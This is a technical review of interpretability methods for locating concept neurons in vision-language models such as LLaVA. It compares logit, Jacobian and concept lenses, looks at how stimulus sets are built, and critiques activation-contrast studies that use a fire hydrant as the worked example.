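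One test used a prompt that required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars before answering "red". The Jacobian lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also returned "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but in lower layers it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". Across six sets of prompts with a known intermediate word, the Jacobian lens recovered that word more often than the logit lens did, by a small margin on two sets and a large one on the other four. On prompts like the Mars one, removing the directions identified by the Jacobian lens also changed the model's output about twice as much as removing those identified by the logit lens.

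The tuned lens, an older alternative, learns a correction for each layer that brings the readout as close as possible to the model's final output. On the Mars prompt, it skipped to "red" well before the last layers. Krojer and colleagues found that it made visual tokens no more interpretable than the logit lens did.

The Jacobian lens doesn't fix everything. Its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers it switches to the predicted next word. It also still outputs only single tokens, so it returned "black" for an email that offered material for blackmail.

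Averaging can also hide real effects. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the individual ones. Suppose the later neuron adds D's signal to the first number in half of all contexts and subtracts it in the other half. The average effect is then zero, so D loses its label even though it affects the output every time. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) gives more reason for confidence in averaging by deriving conditions under which the average approximates the best possible linear readout. The approximation gets worse when the later layers are strongly nonlinear or the vectors don't follow a bell-shaped distribution.

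### Naming whole phrases

Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens to read longer names. They had Claude write passages that stop just before each of about 12,700 common words. Comparing the average residual stream at the end of a word's passages with the average for all the other words gives a direction for that word. This lens doesn't use the unembedding matrix. It returned "blackmail" where the Jacobian lens had returned "black", and it worked about equally well for names of one to four tokens. Its main drawback is that researchers have to list the words in advance.

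Concept Lens, from Gong and colleagues, drops the list. Their main example is a prompt asking for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and to reach it the model should first represent the concept of a black hole. The Jacobian lens ranks "black" eighth. Concept Lens returns this fragment to the model with the prompt, and the model completes it into candidates such as "black hole".

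Concept Lens then builds a vector for each candidate. The model reads the candidate in a fixed prompt that contains an instruction to remember the concept, followed by the statement that the capital of France is Paris. The candidate's vector is what it adds to the residual stream during that unrelated sentence. Concept Lens passes this vector and the original one through the Jacobian lens and ranks the candidates by how well the two directions match. To check that the vectors capture whole words, the researchers split 500 single-token words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". The vector built from the two pieces matched the direction of the original word best in at least 98% of cases.

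The full method was less successful. On 2,400 text prompts in each of five models, it placed the intended concept among its top ten entries in at least one of several middle layers in 36.6% of cases. The rate rose to 54.5% when the method started from the R-lens, a variant of the Jacobian lens that reads early layers better. The template lens's rate was 21.7%, partly because its list contained only about a quarter of the concepts.

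Most of the failures came from the search for candidates. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates by hand, the success rate rose to between 80.2% and 98.8%, depending on the model and the starting lens. A study of fire hydrants could skip the search because its concept is already known. But all of these figures come from text prompts, so the study would still have to show that a picture of a hydrant and the phrase "fire hydrant" produce similar vectors.

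### A lens for images

Huang and Wang adapted the Jacobian lens to models that take in images. Their version, MC-Lens, has one part for the vision encoder and another for the language model, and both return words from the same list. Visual tokens usually far outnumber text tokens, so the language-model part gives each type of token (image, text and formatting) equal weight in the average. Both parts count only effects on text positions.

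Even with these changes, readouts from the visual tokens tended to begin with "photo", "image" or a pair of asterisks. The researchers therefore subtracted the average vector for ordinary photographs, leaving what is specific to each image. The word "bicycle" then ranked much higher for a picture of a bicycle.

MC-Lens also describes a concept by a set of tokens instead of one. For a bicycle, one set contains other forms of the name, such as "bike" and "bicycles". An algorithm builds another by choosing tokens whose weighted directions add up to the closest approximation of what distinguishes the model's vector for a bicycle from its vectors for other concepts. That set includes "road", "riders" and "handle". When Qwen3-VL-8B processed a picture of the Canadian flag, "maple" ranked 116th in the readout, too low to appear in a top-ten list, but was among the five tokens with the largest weights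 in this approximation.

This helps with concepts that no single word covers well, but much less with names like "fire hydrant". The sets still consist of single tokens, so a longer name contributes only its first token. Huang and Wang excluded four of their 50 flags from the measurements because the countries' names were not single tokens.

A word can also rank high because of the question alone. For a question about a skateboard move, "grind" ranked ninth when the model had neither the photograph nor a description of it, and first when it had the photograph. A readout taken just before the answer therefore needs a control without the image.

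### When a plain projection is enough

For some purposes, the logit lens works well. In one 2026 test, LLaVA 1.5 7B processed 39 photographs without a lamp and, when asked whether there was a lamp, said yes every time. The visual tokens told a different story. This table gives the median rank of three kinds of word there, out of 32,000 tokens:

| Word | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Object in the picture | 16 | about 11 |
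| Lamp, absent but named in the question | 111 | 282 |
| Absent object, not named in the question | 430 | 3,142 |

Both lenses separated present objects from absent ones, the logit lens at least as clearly. The test covered only 13 object categories, but a larger study also supports using the logit lens. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) used more than 6,000 images to test whether models represent an object and its colour, material or shape. For a yellow car, their method takes the patches that show the car and checks how the logit lens ranks "yellow" against other colour words at every layer. A small trained classifier then combines the results across layers. Combined with a detector for the object itself, the method reached an ROC-AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA 1.6 and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-VL, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

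These results are compatible with the 24% that Krojer and colleagues report for the logit lens, because their judge received only the top five words, which would exclude a word at rank 11. So a projection can be a good test for a concept that has a single-token name and that the researcher has already chosen, but a poor way to find out what an unfamiliar patch represents.

How well the logit lens works also depends on the model. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki mapped logit lens scores over the image and found that the maps were often poor for Qwen2.5-VL. They improved the maps with extra training that rewards the model for a high "cat" score on patches showing a cat. But this training changes the model, so the sharper maps can't show what the original model's visual tokens represented.

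### What carries over to single neurons

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the residual stream. The 68% and 24% figures describe visual tokens, so they don't estimate how many neurons have a readable meaning. The causes of failure also apply to neurons, because a neuron's word list is computed with the same unembedding matrix and leaves out the effect of the same later layers.

The Jacobian lens is the easiest of the new methods to apply to a neuron because it is one fixed matrix per layer. A researcher can insert it into the neuron's projection and compute $w_{\text{out},i}\,J_l\,W_U$. LatentLens and Concept Lens are harder to apply because they compare whole residual stream vectors. One neuron contributes only a small part of a residual stream vector, and there is little reason to expect that part to resemble the vector for a word in a sentence.

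Even with the Jacobian lens, a typical neuron may have no clear label. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly each feed-forward block responds to different directions in its input. In the middle layers, the directions that the lens associates with words produced about ten times as much output as random directions, while the output weights of single neurons produced about as much as random directions. This suggests that most neurons don't send a word-like signal on their own, though several together might.

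The same researchers also measured how much of a concept the word directions capture. They derived a vector for each concept from the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and approximated it with 16 word directions, which accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Yet swapping this small part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in only 5%. Neurons that contribute to the rest of the vector may respond to the concept just as selectively, but a search by words would probably miss them. These proportions come from text prompts and may differ for images.

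A more accurate projection still does not show what activates the neuron. The Jacobian lens would put "fire" first in neuron D's word list whether D detected hydrants, smoke or anything red.

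## Choosing the images and texts that define the concept

To learn whether neuron D detects hydrants, smoke or anything red, a researcher has to show the model all three and record D's activation. The usual measure is the activation contrast, a neuron's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on inputs without it. But any difference between the two groups of inputs can affect the contrast. For example, photographs of fire hydrants mostly show streets, many of the hydrants are red, and some have writing on or near them.

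The stimulus set, meaning the images and texts shown to the model, determines which concept a study measures, even if the researcher calls it something else. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on any street scene and 0 on everything else. If 90% of the hydrant photographs and 20% of the comparison photographs show a street, its average activations are 1.8 and 0.4, and the contrast of 1.4 makes it look like a hydrant neuron. If 90% of the comparison photographs also show a street, the same neuron has a contrast of zero.

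### How the choice of inputs changes the answer

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, kept an image classifier and a neuron-labelling method fixed and changed only the photographs. They labelled 123 neurons once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, two image collections in which people have marked the objects. For 60 of the neurons, the two labels were very different. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool-table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The researchers suspect that differences between the collections explain the disagreement. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Some of these neurons may respond to both concepts, but the label from one collection usually scored below the method's threshold in the other.

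With text, too, the concept a neuron seems to encode can depend on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that in one dataset, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 of the language model BERT suggested that it encoded song titles, but other datasets suggested different concepts.

*SpurLens* (2025) reports how much more often a model claims to see an absent object when something that usually accompanies it is in the picture. For fire hydrants, the cue was a storm drain in LLaVA 1.6 (a rise of 18.7 percentage points) and GPT-4o-mini (9.3), the street in Llama 3.2 (10.2), and a car in Qwen2-VL (9.0) and Qwen 3.5 (3.3). These figures describe the models' answers, not their neurons, but they suggest that a storm-drain neuron could easily be mistaken for a hydrant neuron.

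One way to expose such companions is to look for similar images that activate the neuron only weakly. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, describe a neuron that responds to cartons but could be mislabeled "cat" because cats often sit in cartons. For each image that strongly activates a neuron, they find the most similar image on which its activation is below average. For the carton neuron, that might be a cat on a sofa. This helps interpret a neuron that has already been selected. It can't supply the comparison images for a search, because choosing images for their low activation guarantees a large contrast for every neuron.

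### Four sources of images

A search needs images with and without a hydrant that are alike in other respects. There are four common ways to get them:

| Source | What stays the same | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled photographs | Only what the researcher matches using labels | Anything without a label |
| Generated images | Roughly what the prompt specifies | Details the generator adds |
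| Photographs with the hydrant edited out | Most of the scene | The filled-in area and accidental changes |
| Photographs with the hydrant masked | Every pixel outside the mask | An unnatural shape where the hydrant was |

Labelled photographs are the most realistic images. The COCO collection has labels for hydrants and cars, so a researcher can compare hydrant photographs with other photographs that contain cars. It has no label for storm drains, so matching those takes extra work.

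Generated images can show unusual combinations, such as a yellow hydrant in a field or a red post box on a pavement. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses them to label neurons in image classifiers. It starts with ten class names, five that the neuron responds to strongly and five random ones. A language model receives the names with their scores and proposes a new concept. An image generator then generates five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds and an attempt at a summary, the highest-scoring concept becomes the label. One neuron's list began with "pool table" at 0.88 and "dumbbell" at 0.72. In the third round, the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46.

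Generated images reflect the biases of the generator. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that different generators produced noticeably different styles, and that labels scored somewhat lower when they were found with one generator and tested with another than when both steps used the same one. For "weighted axis", a concept that is hard to draw, random variations in camera angle and lighting mattered more than the concept itself. A prompt for "a fire hydrant" will probably produce a red one on a pavement unless it specifies otherwise. A study should therefore use the same generator for both groups and vary the scene deliberately.

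Editing a real photograph can change an object while keeping its surroundings. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested some of their labels by asking an image-editing model to remove the labelled object from photographs that strongly activated a neuron. Removing a volcano or a steam train brought the activation of the matching neuron close to zero, and altering or removing a barometer lowered the activation of a "barometer" neuron. Some edits left the object in the picture or changed something unrelated, and for one neuron the activation rose in one of six pictures. Some edited images also had a different resolution from the original, which can lower activations by itself.

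The researchers checked the edits by eye and show examples but give no overall success rate, so the test supports individual labels more than the whole method. Two controls would strengthen the test. Removing a parked car from the same hydrant photograph would show whether removing any object lowers the activation, and running the photograph through the editor without removing anything would show how the processing alone affects it.

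Masking covers the hydrant with a flat colour, noise or blur. It leaves the rest of the picture untouched, but a grey, hydrant-shaped hole may still suggest a hydrant. Even irrelevant patches can change a neuron's activation. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) pasted random 48×48-pixel patches into a corner of images that strongly activated neurons in the classifier VGG19, and the average activation fell from 2.98 to 2.68. Masking an equal area elsewhere in the picture is therefore a useful control. A diffusion model can also guide the choice of what to mask. In LLaVA, the mask should be applied before the vision encoder runs, because the encoder mixes information between patches and neighbouring visual tokens may otherwise still contain information about the hydrant.

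I would use edited pairs for the main comparison because they control best for the street scene, and then check that the selected neurons also respond to hydrants in ordinary photographs.

### Calibrated concept profiles

Even with a well-matched set, a neuron's contrast is hard to interpret without knowing how much its activation normally varies. A contrast of 0.5 is large if the activation normally varies by 0.1 and negligible if it varies by 10. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) proposes a way to correct for this and a way to measure how much the result depends on the particular prompts. The tests used OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, and 188 elements of the Python language, such as the `for` loop.

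A program generates the prompts. It draws variable names, nesting, length and nearby statements at the rates found in about 253,000 real Python files, and logs every choice. The prompts form three sets:

- Set A contains the element in its normal role, such as `for` at the start of a loop.
- Set B contains the same word outside that role, for example in a comment or a string, with similar code around it.
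- Set C is ordinary code, drawn without regard to any particular element.

Wilam records every neuron's activation at the first token of the element. Averaging over set A evens out the peculiarities of single prompts. Subtracting the average over set B removes the neuron's response to the word "for" in any role. Set C provides the scale, through each neuron's mean activation $\mu_i$ and its ordinary spread $\sigma_i$, the standard deviation on ordinary code. Since both depend on where in a prompt the token stands, the method measures them separately for 20 kinds of position, which combine four types of token with five parts of the prompt. The neuron's entry in the profile is then

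$$p_i = \operatorname{mean}_A\!\left(\frac{a_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right) - \operatorname{mean}_B\!\left(\frac{a_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

An entry of 2 means that the neuron responds to the role by two ordinary spreads more than it responds to the word alone.

To measure noise, Wilam draws the prompts twice, using the same eight basic forms of each element but new names and surroundings. Each draw gives a profile with one entry for each of the model's 147,456 neurons. The distance between the two profiles is

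$$d = \sqrt{2(1-\cos)}$$

where cos is the cosine similarity between them. At the median cosine of 0.986, $d$ is about 0.17. If the profiles of two different elements are 0.5 apart, they differ by about three of these noise units. Because both draws share the same eight forms, $d$ leaves out the uncertainty that comes from choosing those forms. For error ranges, Wilam therefore resamples the forms as well.

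Nine checks then test whether the prompts work on the model in question:

| Check | Question | Result on OpenCoder-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated draw | Do both draws give the same profile? | Median cosine 0.986 |
| Convergence | How many prompts does a stable profile need? | Median 56 of 720 |
| Length | Do longer prompts change it? | Median 2.4% of neurons affected, but up to 55% for some statements |
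| Mixture | Do other proportions of the surroundings change it? | Yes, by a median of 2.34 noise units |
| Error ranges | Do they cover the difference between draws? | Accurate at the median, too narrow for 33 elements |
| Companions | Do sets A and B have the same neighbouring code? | No, for all eight elements tested |
| Shuffled labels | Does a profile remain after mixing up A and B? | Real profiles at least 7.2 times the chance threshold |
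| Split halves | Do two halves of one set differ? | Real profiles at least 6.0 times the chance threshold |
| Minimum spread | Does the lower limit on $\sigma_i$ matter? | Hardly, at most 0.035 noise units |

Only the shuffled-label and split-half checks can rule out an interpretation; the others limit what the researcher can claim. The companion check matters most for hydrants, because it tests for the code equivalent of parked cars. Correcting the mismatch for `for` loops moved the profile by 2.95 noise units, but most of the top-ranked neurons stayed the same. Correcting it for `with` statements moved the profile by 5.50 noise units and changed which neurons ranked highest.

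Wilam calls the 5% of neurons with the largest entries the carriers of an element. To test whether they matter, the study set them to zero and measured the model's prediction error where Python's grammar fixes the next token. In the fully trained model, this increased the error more than zeroing random sets of the same size for 14 of 16 elements. The median difference was 0.40 nats, or about a third less probability for the correct token, compared with only 0.06 nats early in training.

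The carriers also depend on more than the word and its role. `for` can start a loop or appear in a comprehension, which is a compact way of building a list, and the carriers for these two roles overlapped by about 25%. Random sets would overlap by 5%, and two draws for the same element overlapped by 87%. The tokenizer has separate tokens for an indented `for` and an unindented one, and their carriers overlapped by only 49%, although both start a loop.

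The 5% rule always selects 7,373 neurons as carriers, whether an element depends on ten neurons or fifty thousand. Which neurons a study reports also depends partly on the choice of scale. When Wilam measured ordinary spread over coarser kinds of position, the new lists of carriers overlapped with the old ones by a median of 73–87%, depending on the version.

### What the three sets could be for hydrants

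Wilam built the method for code and tested it on one model. The fire hydrant version below illustrates how to adapt it, but has not been tested.

Set A would contain photographs with a hydrant. The scene, the weather, the hydrant's colour and size, and nearby objects such as cars and storm drains would vary at the rates found in a large photograph collection. Set B would contain equally many streets, cars and storm drains, but a red post box, a grey bollard or a sign with the word "hydrant" would replace the hydrant. Set C would be random photographs from the same collection. The researcher would average each neuron's activation over the patches that show the hydrant in set A and over the patches that show the substitute in set B, and would measure the spread of its activation over patches in the same part of the picture in set C.

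Suppose a neuron averages 1.9 on hydrants and 0.7 on the substitutes, with an ordinary spread of 0.4, so its entry is (1.9 − 0.7) / 0.4 = 3. If a second draw with new streets gives 1.8 and 0.8, the entry falls to 2.5. The difference between this neuron and another with an entry of 2.8 is therefore weak evidence that one is more selective than the other.

An entry of 3 can mislead, because the 0.7 could be the average of 1.9 on post boxes, 0.1 on bollards and 0.1 on signs. In that case the neuron responds to red objects. The researcher therefore needs to report each substitute separately and require a clear difference from all of them. In code, set B has a natural definition because the word "for" is the same in every role. For hydrants, the researcher has to decide which companions to rule out, and whether a toy hydrant or a drawing of a hydrant belongs in A or B.

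Matching images by colour also requires care with the background. In one test in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, models often named the background colour when asked about the colour of a small object. A red post box against a brick wall is therefore a poor match for a red hydrant on grass.

### Separating the hydrant from its name

To find out whether a neuron responds to hydrants in both images and text, a study has to present the object and the name separately. It also needs inputs with neither, and these have to come in the same format as the input they serve as a comparison for:

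| Condition | Input | Neither, in the same format |
|---|---|---|
| Object without its name | Photograph of a hydrant with no lettering | The same scene with a post box |
| Name without the object | A sentence with "fire hydrant" and no image | The same sentence with "post box" |
| Name as an image | "fire hydrant" printed on a plain background | The same letters scrambled |

In the first condition, the prompt must not mention hydrants, and the researcher should read the visual tokens before the model writes anything, because otherwise the model's own caption supplies the name.

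The choice of which token to read in the sentence matters. Wilam reads the first token of each element, but the model computes its activations at "fire" before it processes "hydrant". Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, use the last token of words that split into several tokens, which is the better choice here.

The sentence should also come without an image. If the name "fire hydrant" is paired with a picture of something else, such as a beach, a neuron that responds to the mismatch could be mistaken for one that responds to the name. Kim and colleagues found such neurons in LLaVA 1.5. They used pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as a dog lying in a meadow or on a bed, and asked about both the meadow and the bed for each image. Some neurons, mostly in the middle layers, had clearly different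 activations for present and absent things, whatever the word was. When the researchers zeroed 900 of these neurons, accuracy on questions with the correct answer "no" fell from 48.0% to 41.5%, whereas it was 48.5% after they zeroed 900 random neurons. If the model requires an image, a plain grey one is safer, though it doesn't remove the mismatch entirely.

An image of the concept's printed name, which *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* used with CLIP, separates a word's meaning from its format, but only if the model can read it. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave models the same questions as text and as images of text, and found that font alone could change accuracy by up to 38 percentage points. Handwriting lowered accuracy the most, even though the two models they checked could transcribe it with few errors. Long names may also be harder to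 read, as *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* reports that models read printed text less accurately when it splits into several tokens. A study should therefore use several common fonts and ask the model to read the words back. If the model can't do so, a neuron's failure to respond is only weak evidence that it isn't selective for the concept.

Scrambled letters are a good comparison because they keep the look of the text but remove its meaning. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, tested CLIP on colour words in the wrong ink, such as "red" in blue. CLIP identified the ink colour correctly only about 20% of the time. Scrambling the letters raised this to about 78%, so the meaning of the word had caused most of the errors. Written words can evidently override other content in a picture, which is a good reason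 to exclude hydrant photographs with lettering and to print the name in black.

A neuron that responds more strongly to the hydrant input than to its comparison in all three conditions is a good candidate for a multimodal hydrant neuron. If it responds to the photograph and the printed name but not to the sentence, the connection between the photograph and the name may come from LLaVA's CLIP encoder. A neuron that responds only to the sentence and the printed name is more likely to be responding to the word itself. To rule out neurons for street furniture in general, the study also needs other comparisons, such as bollards and the word "bollard".

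### Neurons driven by absence

Adding a concept to an input lowers the activation of some neurons, which Hesse and colleagues say encode the concept's absence. This requires a negative connection from whatever detects the concept, and another source of activation for that connection to reduce. For example, a neuron with a ReLU might receive +2 from a street detector and −3 from a hydrant detector. Its activation is 2 on an empty street, 0 on a street with a hydrant, and also 0 on a beach.

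Suppose a neuron activates on images of streets, but not when they contain a hydrant. Researchers who show the model only hydrants would record zero activation every time and conclude that the neuron has nothing to do with them. Looking at the images that activate it most wouldn't help either, because they would all show streets without hydrants, and the researchers would label the neuron "street".

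To see how common this is, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each neuron in the last layer of three image classifiers. They pasted a small patch from another picture into a corner of each image, choosing a patch that gave that neuron a very low activation. In VGG19, the average activation fell to 0.94, compared with 2.68 for random patches. In ResNet-50, it fell from 0.18 to 0.03, compared with 0.16 for random patches. The difference from random patches was statistically significant for all 512 neurons in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in the transformer ViT-B/16.

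These counts probably overstate how many neurons track the absence of something a person could name. The researchers chose the patches for their low activation, so some drop was expected, and a statistically significant drop can be small. Their examples are more informative than the counts. Neurons that responded to one dog breed often had their lowest activations on patches showing a similar breed, which would help the classifier tell the breeds apart.

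A study can find neurons that respond to the absence of hydrants by keeping large negative contrasts as well as positive ones. But a neuron that responds to pavement can also produce a negative contrast, because editing out a hydrant usually means filling the gap with pavement. To distinguish the two, the researcher can add a hydrant to one copy of an image of an empty street and a post box of the same size to another. The pavement neuron loses activation in both copies, while the neuron that responds to the absence of hydrants loses it mainly in the copy with the hydrant.

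LLaVA's gated neurons can have negative activations, so interpreting a contrast also requires knowing the neuron's starting activation. A neuron that goes from 2 to 0 when a hydrant appears has been suppressed, while one that goes from 0 to −3 has become active, even though both contrasts are negative.

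## Comparing activations with the concept present and removed

A well-matched comparison needs many pairs of images, and editing each pair by hand would limit a study to a few concepts. Wang and colleagues automate this by generating scenes that contain the concept, locating it with the image generator's own attention, and replacing it with noise. They then compare each neuron's activation as the model captions the original and edited images. The search doesn't use the model's vocabulary, so it works the same way for a two-word concept like "fire hydrant" as for "dog".

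The study covers the 80 object categories of COCO and two models, LLaVA-NeXT and Janus-Pro-7B. LLaVA-NeXT is the successor to LLaVA 1.5 and uses the same 7-billion-parameter language model, Vicuna. Janus-Pro-7B, from DeepSeek, can also generate images.

### Making the two versions

The generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, receives captions that mention the concept, chosen at random from the Flickr30k photograph collection. It starts from random noise and removes it in 50 steps. At each step, its attention layers link every word of the caption to every region of the picture. These links record where the concept word, such as "dog", had the most influence.

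Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, turn this record into one heat map per word. They enlarge the attention scores from all layers, heads and steps to the size of the image and add them up. Wang and colleagues split each map into high and low scores with k-means clustering, which sorts numbers into groups around their averages, then shrink the result to the vision encoder's grid of 24 × 24 patches. They don't specify how they combine the maps for the two words of "fire hydrant".

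The encoder first converts each patch into a vector. Before it mixes information between patches, the researchers replace the vectors of the high-scoring patches with random numbers.

The masks are only roughly accurate. Tang and colleagues outlined the objects in 200 generated images by hand and compared the outlines with their maps. At the best threshold, the average IoU was 0.65 for ordinary captions and 0.61 for captions with swapped nouns. A mask that covers the whole image scores about 0.2. If the mask and the object are the same size, an IoU of 0.6 means the mask covers three quarters of the object. The rest of the dog stays visible, and an equal area of background turns to noise. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) reports that averaging only the 30 attention heads most relevant to the concept gives more accurate masks for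 animals, and this change would be easy to make.

Even a perfect mask leaves the concept's surroundings visible. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports that vision encoders can apparently infer a concept from its context after its pixels are erased. If the encoder infers a dog from a leash, a dog neuron stays active on the noised image, and the difference between its activations on the original and noised images shrinks.

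Wang and colleagues checked the masks on five concepts: bus, fire hydrant, kite, giraffe and suitcase. They used CLIPScore to measure how well each image still matched the concept's name. Adding noise to the concept's patches lowered this score substantially, but scores for other things in the caption, such as "street" and "trees" for a bus, stayed the same or rose. When they shuffled the mask so that the noise covered the same number of patches at random, the scores hardly changed.

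This shows that the noise affects the concept more than the rest of the scene. But shuffling scatters the noise across the picture, and a bus with a few noisy patches is still easy to recognise. A block of noise with the same shape in another part of the picture would be a stricter control. The researchers also used the shuffled masks only for CLIPScore, and didn't check how many of the neurons they later selected would lose activation with noise anywhere in the image.

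### From two captions to a membership degree

The model then captions both versions. LLaVA-NeXT captioned one original image "a dog swimming in the water" and its noised version "water with ripples". For another image, the caption changed from "a man sitting on the grass next to a red fire hydrant" to "a person sitting on the grass" after noising.

For each neuron $i$ and image $n$, the researchers average the activation over all the tokens of each caption and subtract:

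$$\Delta_i^{(n)} = \operatorname{mean}_{j}\, a_i^{(n)}[j] \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{j}\, a_i'^{(n)}[j]$$

Here $a_i^{(n)}[j]$ is the activation at the $j$-th token of the original image's caption, and $a_i'^{(n)}[j]$ is the same for the noised version. The 100 neurons with the largest differences become candidates for that image. This excludes neurons that become more active when the concept disappears and neurons that respond to the concept with a negative activation.

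Two numbers then summarise each candidate over the $N$ images of a concept. Its stability $c_i$ is the share of images for which it made the top 100. Its size $s_i$ is, by the printed formula, the square root of its average difference over those same images, of which there are $m_i$:

$$c_i = \frac{m_i}{N}, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{n\,\in\,\text{selected}} \Delta_i^{(n)}}$$

The product $c_i s_i$ is the neuron's raw score. The text of the paper, however, calls $s_i$ the "geometric mean" of the differences, which is a different quantity: the $m_i$-th root of their product. An example with four images shows that the choice matters. Neuron E makes the top 100 for three images, and neuron F for one:

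| | Neuron E | Neuron F |
|---|---|---|
| Differences where selected | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 4 |
| Stability | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Root of the average difference | 1 | 2 |
| Score by the printed formula | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Score with a true geometric mean | 0.74 | 1 |

The printed formula ranks the steady neuron E first, whereas a true geometric mean puts F above E because of a single image. The printed formula still has a sensible reading, since the raw score equals the geometric mean of two other numbers, the stability and the average difference over all $N$ images with unselected images counted as zero. For F these are 0.25 and 1, which gives 0.5. The researchers may have meant this, but anyone replicating the work has to find out which version produced the published sets.

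The last step rescales the raw scores so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest 0. If the scores for "dog" ran from 0.1 to 0.9, E would end up at 0.81 and F at 0.5. Wang and colleagues call the result a membership degree, a term from fuzzy set theory. A neuron can belong to a fuzzy set to any degree between 0 and 1, instead of only being in or out as with an ordinary set. One neuron can belong strongly to "dog" and weakly to "cat".

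The rescaling gives every concept a neuron with a membership of 1, even if no neuron responds to it strongly. Membership degrees can therefore be compared within a concept but not between concepts. For example, a neuron with a membership of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.4 for "toaster" may respond more to toasters.

### How many neurons the method finds

The researchers keep the top fifth of each concept's candidates. This leaves an average of 601 neurons in LLaVA-NeXT and 847 in Janus-Pro, or 0.17% and 0.26% of the neurons in their feed-forward layers. As with Wilam's 5% rule, these figures depend on the cut-off and don't measure how many neurons a model uses for a concept such as "dog".

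They do show how much the candidates change from image to image. If 601 neurons are a fifth of the candidates, LLaVA-NeXT had about 3,000 candidates per concept. The paper's cost estimate assumes 200 images per concept. If the experiments used the same number, there were 20,000 places in the top 100s, so the average candidate made the top 100 for fewer than seven images. The neurons that were kept appeared more often, but they can have averaged at most 29 images, or about 15%, because each rejected candidate took up at least one place. A neuron in 101st place may still respond to the concept, so the kept neurons weren't necessarily inactive for the other 85%, but a typical neuron in a "dog" set was not among the 100 strongest responders for most pictures of dogs.

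The sets also overlap between similar concepts. For pairs of concepts, the researchers compared how the neurons rank by membership. The rankings were strongly correlated within a COCO group, such as animals, and only weakly between groups. The researchers take this as a sign that the model shares neurons among related concepts. However, the search would favour such neurons anyway, because it compares a dog with noise and never with a cat. It therefore selects a neuron that responds to all animals as easily as one that responds only to dogs.

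On one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, generating an image takes about 1.4 seconds, and running the model on both versions takes another 3.7. With 200 images per concept, each concept takes about 17 minutes, and all 80 would take just under a day. The researcher can then reuse the sets.

### Comparison with the 2023 methods

Wang and colleagues compare their neurons with those chosen by the gradient score and the contribution score. The first test, which Pan and colleagues also used, compares the top ten tokens of each neuron with the concept's name. It uses only the top 5% of each set, about 30 neurons in LLaVA-NeXT and 42 in Janus-Pro, and leaves out neurons with unreadable tokens. For concepts with single-token names, the averages on three measures of text similarity were:

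| Model | Measure | Gradient score | Contribution score | Activation contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | BERTScore | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.560 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | MoverScore | 0.641 | 0.649 | 0.652 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | LaBSE | 0.376 | 0.400 | 0.406 |
| Janus-Pro | BERTScore | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.534 |
| Janus-Pro | MoverScore | 0.638 | 0.630 | 0.629 |
| Janus-Pro | LaBSE | 0.354 | 0.374 | 0.375 |

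The new method leads in five of the six rows, but its lead over the contribution score never exceeds 0.011, and it comes last on MoverScore in Janus-Pro. The paper gives no error ranges, so some of these gaps may be noise.

The test relies on the vocabulary projection, which the method was meant to avoid. It also favours the contribution score, which uses the same projection to select neurons. The activation contrast does about as well without the projection, which is modest evidence for the contrast method.

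A score of 0.65 is hard to interpret because the comparison includes no random neurons. Results from Pan and colleagues suggest that meaningless neurons might score about the same. Their highest-activation baseline, whose tokens for "church" are mostly punctuation and fragments, still reached a MoverScore of 0.664 in LLaVA and 0.656 in InstructBLIP. Those experiments used other models and images, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that small differences around 0.65 mean little.

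The method's main claimed advantage is that it handles multi-token concepts, but its scores for them are lower: 0.411, 0.551 and 0.335 in LLaVA-NeXT, and 0.393, 0.547 and 0.297 in Janus-Pro. Wang and colleagues call these scores "competitive" but report no other method's scores. They could have compared their method with that of Pan and colleagues, which represents a multi-token noun by its first token. If that baseline had done badly, as it might well have, the paper would have had direct evidence for its central claim.

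The example neurons vary in how closely they match the concept. For "sports ball", one of the top three neurons in LLaVA-NeXT promotes "ball" and another promotes "soc", "fut" and "vol", which look like the beginnings of "soccer", "futbol" and "volleyball". For "traffic light", the top three promote words for signs, words for exits, and the colours blue, yellow, red and green. These neurons would plausibly be active on an image of a junction with or without a traffic light. In Janus-Pro, the top neuron for "traffic light" promotes "traffic".

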